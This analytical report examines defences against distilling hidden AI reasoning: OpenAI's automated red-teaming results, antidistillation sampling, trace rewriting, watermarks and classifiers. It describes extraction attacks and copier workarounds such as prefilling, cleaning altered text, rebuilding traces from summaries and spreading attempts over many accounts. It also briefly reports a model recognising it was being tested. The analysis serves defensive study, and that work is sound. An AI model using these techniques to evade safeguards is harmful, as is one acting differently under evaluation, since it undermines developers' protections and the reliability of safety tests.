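OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, each trying to extract protected reasoning from the model under test, a method Webindia123 calls automated red-teaming. According to 日本時事新聞, the attackers saw only what an outside user sees and changed their methods in response to the model's replies. This makes the test harder to pass than a fixed list of old attacks, because an attacker can try something else after a refusal.

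| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | about 270-fold |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | about 25-fold |

The percentages are average attack success rates across the six attackers. Press reports led with the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%, which is for reasoning from an earlier request. But a copier can choose which kind of reasoning to target. The success rate for the easier kind fell by a factor of 60, from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra (reasoning from an earlier request) to 0.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra (reasoning from the current request).

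The API rules probably explain why the easier target changed, since they protect only reasoning from earlier requests. If the refusal training and the classifiers made both kinds of attack 25 times less successful, they would have cut the 54.0% to about 2%, and the API rules would account for the remaining tenfold drop. This is a rough guess, since the training may have helped more against one kind of attack than the other.

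### What the averages leave open

Neither 日本時事新聞 nor Webindia123 explains how OpenAI decided that an attack had succeeded. OpenAI may have counted only long passages that matched the trace word for word, or it may have accepted a few sentences or a close paraphrase. If it required a long exact match, some attempts counted as failures could have leaked half a trace, which is still useful for training. The share of the trace recovered in each attempt would be more informative than a yes or no.

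It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as one attempt. The attackers adapt to replies, so an attempt may be an exchange of many messages, and 500 attempts could mean several thousand requests.

The two articles don't give the number of attempts either, which matters a lot when the rate is this close to zero. If OpenAI saw 2 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. With 20 successes in 10,000, it narrows to about 0.12% to 0.31%.

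One of the six attackers could also have succeeded much more often than the average. If all six made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.9% could mean that five always failed and the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time. A copier who used the sixth attacker would need about 19 attempts per success instead of 111. Separate rates for the six attackers would show whether their success was this uneven.

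Both articles give rates only for the Astra models, so they don't show how easily GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, leaks. Separate figures for Sol are needed because it also has advanced hacking skills. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety report on the two models, quotes the company's finding that both reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. If Sol leaked more easily than Astra, someone copying a model for its hacking skills could use Sol instead.

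### From success rates to training sets

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, a copier needs on average 1/p attempts for one success. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an example of a modest training set, the last column of the table below uses the 5,231 responses on which Libon and colleagues trained their small student model.

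| Success rate | Attempts per success | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts for 5,231 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.0% (earlier request, before) | about 2 | almost 100% | about 9,700 |
| 22.9% (current request, before) | about 4 | almost 100% | about 22,800 |
| 0.9% (current request, now) | 111 | 60% | about 581,000 |
| 0.2% (earlier request, now) | 500 | 18% | about 2.6 million |

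At the new rates, a curious individual would find it almost impossible to collect many traces, but a company with a budget could still do it. If each attempt cost 10 cents (an invented figure), the 5,231 traces would have cost about $970 from GPT-6 Astra and would now cost about $58,000 by the easier route, which an AI developer could easily afford.

The number of failures is a bigger obstacle to a copier than the price. At a 54.0% success rate, a copier fails less than once per trace on average. At 0.9%, it fails about 110 times per trace, and each failure gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. If each of the 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July had been a complete attempt, they would have produced about 8,600 traces at the old rate and 144 at the new one.

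A campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges, could still collect about 259,000 traces at a 0.9% success rate. But it would also produce more than 28 million failed extraction attempts, which OpenAI would very likely notice.

### One working method is enough

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because a copier who finds a method that works can use it again.

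If an attacker has 500 methods and each works 0.2% of the time, collecting 5,231 traces takes about 2.6 million attempts. If one method always works and the other 499 never do, the average success rate is still 0.2%, but collecting the same number of traces takes at most 5,730 attempts: up to 500 to find the working method and get the first trace, and 5,230 to get the rest.

The 18% in the table depends on this just as much. In the second version, it still holds if someone picks a method at random for each of the 100 attempts. If they instead pick one method and repeat it 100 times, they have only a 0.2% chance of getting any traces, but if the method works, they get 100.

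Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, because a model's replies vary. The July campaign looks closer to the second, since the operators described in OpenAI's September report had a method and were using it at scale.

To find out how close the new defences are to the second version, OpenAI could rerun every attack that succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, using several hundred new questions. If the best attack then worked 1% of the time, the averages would be a fair guide to a copier's costs. If it worked 80% of the time, the averages would be badly misleading, and the important figure would be how many traces a copier could collect before OpenAI noticed and blocked the method.

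Attackers can also improve with practice, so their success rate may rise with effort. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), measured how the probability of success changed with the attacker's resources in several kinds of attack. Similar measurements for reasoning extraction would show whether a determined attacker's success rate stays near 1% or keeps rising.

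### New model, new safeguards

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra under the old safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra under the new ones, so the results can't show how much the change of model and the change of safeguards each contributed. Testing GPT-6 Astra with the new safeguards and GPT-6.2 Astra with the old ones would separate the two effects. OpenAI has already begun applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so it could run much of the first test now. The second is harder because the refusal training is part of the model.

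*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* found that giving a model more compute for reasoning made it more resistant to many attacks, though not all. If GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned for longer in the test than GPT-6 Astra did, that may explain some of the improvement. Running both models at several levels of reasoning effort would help to check this.

The safeguards aimed at distillation probably account for most of the 60-fold fall with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Extraction resembles jailbreaking, so a general gain in robustness is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

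Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). A model that suspects a test may be more careful than usual. This is a smaller problem here than in most safety tests, because an obvious attack should make the model more careful whether it comes from OpenAI or a copier. It would matter for attacks hidden in ordinary work. OpenAI could check for this effect by replaying requests from real campaigns, with their original conversations, and comparing the results with those of the automated attackers.

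The results may also overstate how well GPT-6.2 Astra resists attacks if its refusal training included attacks by the same six models. The attackers can adapt, but a language model told to invent new attacks tends to repeat familiar ideas, which GPT-6.2 Astra may have learned to recognise. Testing with six models that weren't used in the training would give a fairer result.

### People and their accounts

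The published rates come from AI attackers, but people found the most damaging weakness so far, the one behind the July campaign. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar result from outside researchers, in which an attacker could pass a capable model's encrypted reasoning to a cheaper model from the same family, which wrote it out word for word.

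Finding that weakness required understanding how the API handles a conversation, as well as skill with words. The six attackers had the same information as an outside user, but they may not have been able to do everything an outside user can, such as write software that rearranges a conversation or switches models halfway through. If they could only send messages, the test may have missed the kind of attack that worked in July. OpenAI could invite outside specialists to attack the complete API, pay them for each reliable method they find, and publish how many hours it took to find the first one.

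Account bans, by contrast, make extraction harder than the success rates suggest, because the reported rates cover attempts to extract reasoning and don't include the effect of losing an account. Suppose OpenAI bans a copier's account after 20 attempts on average. Collecting the 5,231 traces would then have required about 480 accounts at the old rate of 54.0%, and would require about 29,000 at 0.9%. That is a little more than the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic counted in the Alibaba campaign, so a very large operation might still manage it, but a small one would struggle.

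OpenAI could measure this directly by running a mock campaign. It could give a red team money to buy accounts as a copier would, without telling its own investigators, and count the readable traces the team collected before losing its last account. Anthropic's estimate that its defences cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99% is closer to such a count than OpenAI's success rates are.

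The success rates should also be reported with a false positive rate, because a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on OpenAI's test. OpenAI could measure the false positive rate by running the same safeguards, at the same settings, on a large sample of ordinary traffic.

### What the student still learns

OpenAI protects the traces to keep dangerous abilities out of copied models, and a lower extraction rate measures that only indirectly. A model's ability doesn't usually fall in proportion to the amount of training data. As an invented example, suppose a student model's score rises by 3 points each time the number of traces doubles. A copier who obtains one-sixtieth as many traces loses about six doublings, or 18 points. That would be a substantial loss, but much smaller than a sixtyfold drop in ability.

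The copier may also not need the real traces. Javaheri and colleagues gave a weak model the summaries and answers of a stronger one and had it write longer reasoning to fit them. This rebuilt reasoning had to be about as useful for training as the original, but didn't have to match it. They trained a student with 3 billion parameters on the rebuilt reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. The student improved about as much as one trained on the full original traces.

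They could make that comparison because they had the full traces from an open teacher. They also tried the method on three closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and concluded that summaries offer little protection once a copier adds reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's test, this approach would never count as a successful attack, because it doesn't extract protected reasoning.

OpenAI's own experiment was more favourable to hiding traces, since the student with exact traces kept a lead at the largest budget even after reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's summary student apparently learned from summaries that nobody had expanded first, and it faced security tasks much harder than the mathematics problems Javaheri and colleagues used. Javaheri and colleagues' students were also very small by current standards. Rebuilt reasoning may be good enough for school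 mathematics but miss details that matter in exploiting a browser.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that developers should judge a defence by how well the student performs after reinforcement learning, because a serious copier will use it too. OpenAI did this when it compared exact traces with summaries, but it tested only cases in which the copier gets every trace or none. Someone attacking GPT-6.2 Astra today would get a few stolen traces and as many summaries and answers as their accounts allowed.

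OpenAI could train one student on that mixture, a second on what the same effort would have obtained from GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards, and a third on expanded summaries alone. A fourth student would have no teacher, and all four would need the same reinforcement learning. If the first student performed about as well as the fourth, the defences would be protecting the ability itself. If it performed about as well as the second, the drop from 54.0% to 0.2% would have made little difference to what a copier can build.

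## What other defences exist, and how do they compare?

Anthropic published an account of its own defences on 12 October 2026, nearly six weeks before OpenAI's document. The two companies protect hidden reasoning in much the same way. Academic researchers have mostly left the teacher model's text visible and instead made it less useful for training, or put a mark in it that later shows up in the student model.

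### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic, like OpenAI, sends Claude's reasoning to API developers in encrypted blocks. According to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that a returned block comes with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. The developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes further limits on which models and accounts can use a block. These rules resemble OpenAI's but differ in several details.

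| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Developer edits an earlier message | API drops the later reasoning and answers | API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning |
| Developer deletes a whole earlier message | Allowed | Counts as a change |
| Where the history check applies | GPT-6.2 and later | All accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; only newer accounts on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models |
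| Another customer's account sends the reasoning | API drops it | API drops it on four recent models, unless the accounts are linked |
| Reported false positive rate | None | Below 0.1% |

"Newer accounts" are those opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with them because it sees the most distillation-related abuse from them. The exemption for older accounts presumably makes them more valuable to copiers, who may be able to buy them on the grey market. Anthropic has ended the exemption only for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

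The account limit also makes bans more effective, because a copier who collects encrypted blocks through one account and is then banned cannot extract the reasoning through another. The API can also reject blocks from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. OpenAI's rule on organisations should have a similar effect, though neither company can recover reasoning that a copier already has in readable form.

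Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier against extraction attempts. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, but doesn't explain the two stages. Usually in such a design, the first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic, and a slower, more accurate second stage examines the requests the first flags. If the first stage flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly upheld 4% of those flags, the combined false positive rate would be 0.08%.

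Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. A fast ban limits how much an account can take, but it also gives the operator the quick feedback that OpenAI avoids by banning a whole group at once.

### Anthropic's student experiment

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has compared students trained on full traces with students trained on summaries. It used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher and tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, for which a model has to write working repairs. The student trained on full traces solved 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, according to 许.

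If each student tried each task once, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the 8.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also close to the 7.8 points that OpenAI found on SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning. Two companies using different teachers and different tests found similar advantages, which is more persuasive than either result alone.

The student with summaries still reached 89% of the other student's score. Like the press reports of OpenAI's experiment, 许 gives no score for the student before distillation.

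### Counting successes and counting tokens

Anthropic estimates that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens they extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". OpenAI's headline figure, the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% that O’Shei also reports, is a success rate per attempt. The two are related by

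H = A × p × ℓ

where H is the number of reasoning tokens that copiers harvest, A the number of attempts, p the probability that an attempt succeeds and ℓ the average number of tokens from a success. OpenAI measured p in a test. Anthropic estimated the change in H in real traffic.

Part of Anthropic's reduction could well come from fewer attempts, since it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic from distillers. Suppose copiers used to make a million attempts, succeeded 20% of the time and got 2,000 tokens from each success, for a total of 400 million tokens. If new safeguards cut the success rate to 5% and bans cut the attempts to 200,000, the total falls by 95% to 20 million, although each attempt is still a quarter as likely to succeed as before. The total would also fall by 95% if the success rate stayed the same and copiers moved 95% of their attempts to another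 company's model.

Copiers can also partly offset a defence by making more attempts. If OpenAI's safeguards made each attempt 60 times less likely to succeed and copiers responded with ten times as many attempts, the number of successes would fall only sixfold, or by 83%.

Anthropic's estimate covers real copiers, who risk losing their accounts, but it includes only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. OpenAI knows about every attempt in its test, but its six attackers may not behave like real ones. It would be useful for each company to publish both kinds of measure.

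Anthropic calls its evidence early, and the range is wide, because a 90% reduction leaves copiers with ten times as many reasoning tokens as a 99% reduction. The description attached to its post also claims more broadly that the company has reduced "the rate of distillation by more than 90%". A fall in reasoning tokens doesn't establish that, because copiers can still train on Claude's answers.

### Antidistillation sampling

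A developer that wants to show its model's reasoning could instead change the text so that a student model learns less from it. Companies may already do something like this on a small scale. Libon and colleagues cite leaked Claude Code source code, which showed that Anthropic's API added fake tool definitions to some sessions.

The best-known academic method is antidistillation sampling, from the 2025 paper of that name. Instead of drawing each token at random according to the teacher's ordinary probabilities, it shifts the draw towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them. In simplified form, the teacher picks token x with probability

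q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · h(x))

where p(x) is the ordinary probability, h(x) is the estimated harm to the student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally.

The developer can't know which student model a copier will train, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in model. It works out which slight change to the stand-in's parameters would make the stand-in worse at a task such as mathematics. If that change also makes the stand-in more likely to write a certain token, training a student to write that token should make the student worse at the task too.

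Suppose the teacher is choosing between "subtract", at 90%, and "hence", at 10%, with invented harms of 0 and 2. At λ = 1, the weight of "hence" rises from 0.1 to 0.74, and its probability rises to 45%. At λ = 2, its probability is 86%, so both the reader and the copier usually see a word that the teacher would otherwise rarely choose.

The method also makes the teacher's answers considerably less accurate for honest users. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

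### How strong is the copier?

Libon and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich, object that such a result has no clear meaning until somebody specifies what the copier can do. They propose a description with three parts:

- **The query budget, Q**, is the number of requests the copier can make.
- **The data budget, D**, is the number of different questions it has.
- **The interface, P**, covers what the copier can send, what the developer does to the output, and what comes back.

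They separate Q from D because good questions and API requests have very different costs. A copier with more requests than questions can repeat a question when the answer is poor, while one with more questions than requests has to choose which to ask. They don't count work on the copier's own computers, since the developer can't limit it.

Nearly all previous evaluations assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the unaltered replies. Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 questions, but gave the copier more options. They tried five values of λ, up to the highest at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

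| What the copier does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Asks each question once and uses the text unchanged | Large loss of accuracy; at higher λ, worse than with no distillation |
| Deletes repeated passages first | Recovers much of the loss; better than with no distillation at all five values of λ |
| Also makes at least twice as many requests as it has questions, retrying wrong answers | Almost full recovery at the three lowest values of λ |
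| Also supplies the first word of each reply | About 5 points better again; almost full recovery at all five values with the larger budgets |

Cleaning works because the altered teacher often repeats itself, and a simple program can find and delete the repetitions. Retrying wrong answers added little unless the copier could exceed the original number of requests.

Prefilling, or supplying the start of a model's reply, works against antidistillation sampling because one ordinary word is enough to make the rest of the text less erratic. Copiers can do this only if the developer allows it. DeepSeek's API does, while Anthropic removed prefilling starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Antidistillation sampling could therefore look successful in a paper but fail behind an API that allows prefilling.

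Libon and colleagues have a good argument for giving the copier the larger budget. The defence also gives honest users wrong answers, so they have to ask again. If each request had a 70% chance of a correct answer, users would need 1.43 requests per question on average, and the developer could hardly forbid the copier the same number. Raising λ makes the text worse but also justifies more retries. When Libon and colleagues gave the copier this "matched" budget, the student recovered almost completely at the higher values of λ.

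The experiment used small models and easy mathematics. The copier also had the correct answers, so it knew which questions to retry. Identifying those questions would be harder in open-ended work that has no answer key, but cleaning and prefilling don't need one.

### The same three questions about OpenAI's test

OpenAI's published rates are clearest about the interface. The attackers saw what an outside user sees. OpenAI gives separate rates for earlier and current reasoning, which are in effect results for two interfaces, and only one of these has an old encrypted block to attack. The press reports don't give the query budget or the data budget.

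The safeguards have changed which of those budgets matters more. Suppose a copier spreads 20,000 independent attempts evenly across 1,000 good questions. At the old success rate of 54.0%, it would almost certainly get a trace for every question, and with 20,000 questions it would get about 10,800 traces, so its limit was the supply of questions. At 0.9%, it would get traces for about 165 of the 1,000 questions, and having 20,000 questions would raise that to only about 180, so its limit is now the number of attempts.

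OpenAI should therefore report how many attempts its attackers made on each question. Repeated attempts could also help a copier in a way that a success rate doesn't measure. If one attempt leaks the start of a trace and another leaks the end, both may count as failures, but the copier can easily join the pieces.

Libon and colleagues recommend retesting a defence whenever the API changes. OpenAI's API changed substantially in July, when GPT-5.6 began to reread reasoning from earlier turns. A success rate measured before such a change may not hold after it.

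### Rewriting and restyling the reasoning

Antidistillation sampling interferes with each word as the teacher writes it. A developer can also let the teacher finish, then have a second model rewrite the trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the rewriting instructions that most harm the performance of student models. One model proposed instructions, and the researchers scored each by training small students on the rewritten traces and measuring how much worse they did. The best instructions went back to the model as examples for the next round.

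The winning version cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% while keeping the final answers correct. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on a harder set of mathematics problems, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. A leading developer protecting its best model probably wouldn't see this improvement, because it has no stronger model to make the corrections.

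Ma and colleagues report that paraphrasing the rewritten traces made them even worse for training. But they used an old and fairly weak paraphrasing program, and a copier could use a much better model.

The method also did less well when other researchers tested it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against different ways of training a student, with 1,000 requests each. Trace rewriting had a fairly consistent but modest effect. The effect of antidistillation sampling depended on how the copier trained the student, which a developer can't control. It hurt the student when the copier generated its own follow-up questions, but had little effect when the student simply imitated the teacher's replies or learned to prefer them to its own.

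A newer proposal changes the teacher's style instead of its individual words. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, start from earlier evidence that students gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating how a teacher writes. They collected pairs of answers to the same question, one plain and one in a disruptive style, and recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The average difference between the two gives a direction, v, that corresponds to the style. While the model answers a suspected copier, the developer changes each activation x to

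x + α‖x‖v

where v has length 1, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and α sets the strength. The four styles include heavy jargon, a digression into an irrelevant problem, and a wrong approach that the model later corrects. The system switches among them so that a copier can't easily learn to filter one out. This needs no second model, so it adds little delay.

Students trained on the mixture lost roughly 6 to 12% of their accuracy on mathematics. One student trained on the digressions alone lost 32%. Simple paraphrasing didn't repair the text, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay repaired it by asking a 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite the reasoning plainly. For three of the four styles, the repaired traces became easier to learn from, apparently because they were long and detailed. A copier able to train a serious rival to Claude or GPT-6.2 can run a model of that size.

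Style steering also assumes that the developer already knows whom to mislead. A student with half its training text in the altered styles did about as well as a student with none, and the loss became pronounced at 75%. Liu and colleagues found that detectors that examine only questions recognised the copier that generated its own follow-ups, but could hardly distinguish a copier's ordinary-looking questions from honest traffic. A developer that could identify three quarters of a copier's requests could also block them. Ngo and Chattopadhyay reply that a block alerts the copier, who then opens new accounts, while a copier who receives bad text keeps paying for it. That is an advantage, but an honest user whom the detector flags by mistake would get worse explanations without knowing why.

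### Altering the text or withholding it

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared defences that alter a teacher model's replies with defences that withhold part of them. The nine settings were three strengths of paraphrasing, wrong answers in 5, 15 or 30% of the replies, two length limits, and removal of the working. Jiang trained a student model on each version of the same 10,000 replies and tested it on mathematics, programming and general conversation.

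Only one of the 27 results showed a large effect. A student model trained on replies with the working removed solved 31.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained on the full replies. In the other 26 results, the student kept at least 93% of the score it achieved with full replies. With the strongest paraphrasing, its mathematics score was slightly higher, at 69.4%. Putting wrong answers in 30% of the replies lowered its conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but did not lower its programming score.

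These conditions favour the developer, because Jiang's copier didn't clean or check anything. Ma and colleagues' much stronger results from rewriting are compatible with this, since they searched for changes that would harm a student, while Jiang's paraphrasing was meant to preserve the meaning.

DistillGuard thus supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's decision to hide reasoning instead of corrupting it, but its results have two limitations. The student was already a capable model, so training it on bare answers may have taught it to stop writing out its working. Some of the fall to 31.4% could therefore be damage that a sensible copier would notice and avoid. Removing the working also had no effect on programming, which most of the reported campaigns targeted. The programming test asked for short functions, where the answer contains most of what there is to learn. Anthropic's student models had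 to make repairs in large projects, which takes much more planning, and the traces did help them.

### Making extra accounts less useful

None of these methods for altering text deals with a campaign's main strength, its thousands of accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make extra accounts less useful without changing what any single user experiences. A model uses random numbers to choose among possible tokens, and normally every request gets fresh ones. In this scheme, the server derives them from the topic of the request and the number of times that account has asked about the topic.

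A user with one account never gets the same random numbers twice within a topic, so the answers vary as usual. But requests in the same position, such as each account's first on a topic, get the same numbers in every account. If 50 students each ask the same question as their first on that topic, they all get the same answer and can't tell unless they compare.

A copier in effect compares the answers by putting them all into one training set. In the simplest version of the scheme, where requests contain no question, K accounts making T requests each produce only T different outputs between them, instead of KT. The usual bound on the gap between a student model's performance on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger than it would be if every output were different.

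The effect is weaker against real copiers because they ask different questions, and the same random numbers then still lead to different answers. Diao and colleagues nevertheless report that students with 7 to 8 billion parameters became worse at mathematics and programming when they learned from a large teacher under the scheme. The scheme would be least useful against a copier who wants one trace for each of many unrelated questions. Its main advantage is that wrongly suspecting someone does no harm, since the server treats every account alike.

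### Watermarks

Watermarking may provide evidence of copying after it happens, but it doesn't prevent it. The developer puts a hidden pattern into its model's text. A student model trained on that text picks up the pattern, and the developer then tests the student for it.

Ma and colleagues also used their rewriting method to watermark traces, by inserting a statement linking an arbitrary trigger to an arbitrary response into 10% of them. A student model trained on these traces tends to give the response when the trigger appears. With 20 test questions, the researchers detected the watermark at least 99% of the time in all three students, and with five questions, 55 to 100% of the time. They recorded almost no false alarms. An older method, which replaces words with synonyms, also detected most of the copies, but with five questions it wrongly flagged models that hadn't been trained on the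 traces in more than three quarters of the trials.

An accusation against a company would need more evidence than this. Each false alarm rate comes from 100 trials, and a true rate of about 3% could still produce no false alarms in that many. The trials also used only three innocent models, testing each repeatedly with different questions, and another innocent model might behave differently.

Liu and colleagues had less success with three other watermarks. The signals often failed to survive the student's training, and in some cases the watermarked student looked less suspicious than an unmarked one. Translating the text into French and back weakened one signal but also lowered the student's accuracy from 58% to 49%, so removing a watermark can also remove much of the ability the copier wanted. A method that looks for similarities between models, without any watermark, couldn't reliably tell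 copies from unrelated models.

A reliable watermark would be most useful in disputes like the one over Kimi K3. Because Moonshot released the model's weights, outsiders could test for it themselves instead of relying on evidence that Anthropic and the American government keep secret. A positive result would show that marked text had reached the training data, but not who collected it, since Moonshot could have bought the text from a reseller or picked it up from the open web.

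## What do the defences cost legitimate users?

The defences in OpenAI's November document restrict what customers' software can do with a conversation, and they will sometimes block a legitimate request. They don't change the model's answers, unlike antidistillation sampling, which protects a model by making its answers worse for everyone.

### Software that edits the conversation

Many programs edit a long conversation before sending it back to the API, for example by replacing old messages with a summary, shortening tool results or changing the instructions halfway through. Since GPT-6.2, such an edit makes the API drop the model's reasoning from after the edited point. Customers then wait longer, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, warns that answers can get worse and that the model may use more tokens to repeat earlier work.

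How much this costs depends on caching. The API stores recently sent text so that the model doesn't have to process it again, and OpenAI charges much less for reusing it, but only the text before the first change in the conversation can be reused. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives the standard rates for GPT-6.2 Astra per million tokens as $0.40 for cached input, $10 for input newly written to the cache for 30 minutes, and $40 for output, including reasoning.

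Suppose a programming agent has a cached conversation of 120,000 tokens. The first 10,000 are instructions and questions, the next 30,000 are a log, and the remaining 80,000 are later work, including 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The next message has 1,000 tokens and normally needs 2,000 tokens of output. This example assumes that if the developer's software cuts the log to 2,000 tokens before sending that message, the model has to redo half of the lost reasoning. It also assumes that using OpenAI's compaction function on the whole conversation instead takes 10,000 tokens of output.

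| What the software does | Cached input | Newly written input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the message at the end | 120,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | $0.14 |
| Shortens the log, if the API kept the reasoning | 10,000 | 83,000 | 2,000 | $0.91 |
| Shortens the log under the GPT-6.2 rule | 10,000 | 67,000 | 10,000 | $1.07 |
| Compacts the conversation, then adds the message | 120,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 | $0.64 |

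Shortening the log makes this step nearly eight times as expensive as adding the message at the end. But 78 cents of the increase comes from losing the cache, which would happen without any defence against distillation. The lost reasoning adds only 16 cents, because the customer no longer pays to send it. If the API drops R tokens of reasoning and the model rewrites a share f of them, the extra cost in dollars is

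R × (40f − 10) / 1,000,000

The customer's bill stays the same if the model rewrites a quarter of the reasoning it lost. If it rewrites less, the bill falls, but the model continues without most of that reasoning. A lower bill can therefore hide a worse answer, which is the more serious problem. With GPT-6.2 Sol, every price in the example is a quarter as high.

Keeping the full log is usually the cheapest remedy. Removing 28,000 cached tokens saves about one cent per request, so even if the reasoning survived, the developer would need about 70 more requests to recover the 78 cents. Shortening the log makes more sense after a break long enough for the cache to expire, because the model then has to process everything again anyway. In that case, the step costs $1.29 with the full log and $1.17 with the short one.

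However, a model can take in only so much text, so OpenAI lets developers set a length at which its server automatically compacts the conversation. The result carries forward the main points of the earlier reasoning in fewer tokens, according to OpenAI's *Compaction*. Because it is encrypted, developers can't check what it leaves out, whereas they could check a summary of their own. Compaction is wasteful for short conversations. In a sample call in OpenAI's technical reference, compacting 139 tokens of input takes 438 tokens of output.

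The problem of changing instructions partway through a conversation is easier to fix. With GPT-6.2, the API places its separate instructions field after the conversation, so changing it shouldn't affect anything earlier. OpenAI recommends putting permanent instructions in the first message, where they can be cached. For 10,000 tokens of instructions, this cuts the price from 8 cents per request to less than half a cent.

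Removing a secret is harder. If a company's customer pastes a password into a conversation, blacking it out counts as an edit, and the company loses the later reasoning. OpenAI's rule allows the company to delete the whole message instead, but the reasoning may repeat the password, and nobody at the company can read it to check. Anthropic advises developers to remove all reasoning that comes after the first appearance of a secret or personal data. This is safer, although the model works less well without the reasoning.

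Developers who can't rewrite their software quickly can stay with GPT-6 Astra, which costs 25% more than GPT-6.2 Astra for ordinary input and output. For a similar change, Anthropic recommends dropping the reasoning only as a stopgap, because this can greatly increase output tokens. Anthropic also expects that developers will most often have to change their programs because their software summarises conversations, so the problem probably affects many ordinary products.

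### Wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic reports that its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI's November document gives no false positive rate, according to 日本時事新聞.

Even a rate of 0.1% means that most blocks are wrong when attacks are as rare as in the earlier example, with 1,000 among 10 million requests. In general, the share of blocks that are right is

a × c / (a × c + (1 − a) × f)

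where a is the share of requests that are attacks, c the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate. With every attack caught, this gives:

| False positive rate | Blocks that are right, 1 attack in 10,000 requests | Blocks that are right, 1 attack in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001% | 91% | 99% |

The share of the same classifier's blocks that are correct is therefore much higher during a large campaign than in a quiet week. If OpenAI published only that share, a rise might only reflect an increase in attacks. The false positive rate is more useful to customers because it doesn't depend on how many attackers there are.

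Even if the classifier blocks few legitimate requests on average, it may block some users much more often. It is most likely to misjudge requests that resemble extraction, such as a mathematics teacher's request for every step of a solution or an auditor's question about how an agent reached a decision. If such requests make up 1% of legitimate traffic and account for all the mistakes, an average error rate of 0.1% means the classifier blocks 10% of them. OpenAI could publish a separate error rate for requests that ask for explanations.

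Customers can rephrase a blocked request, although repeated attempts may look even more like an attack. Companies that build on the API can look for patterns in a dashboard that OpenAI has provided since June, which shows blocked requests by end user if the company labels its users.

A two-stage classifier like Anthropic's also reduces the mistakes, because a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a classifier that read both sides of each conversation had more than halved successful jailbreaks but needed 50% more computing power, so the company added a first stage that needs less computation.

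When Claude Fable's safeguards flag a request as suspected distillation, an Opus model takes over and Anthropic discloses the switch, according to the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. A legitimate user whose request is flagged still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the replacement can't read the reasoning of the model that refused.

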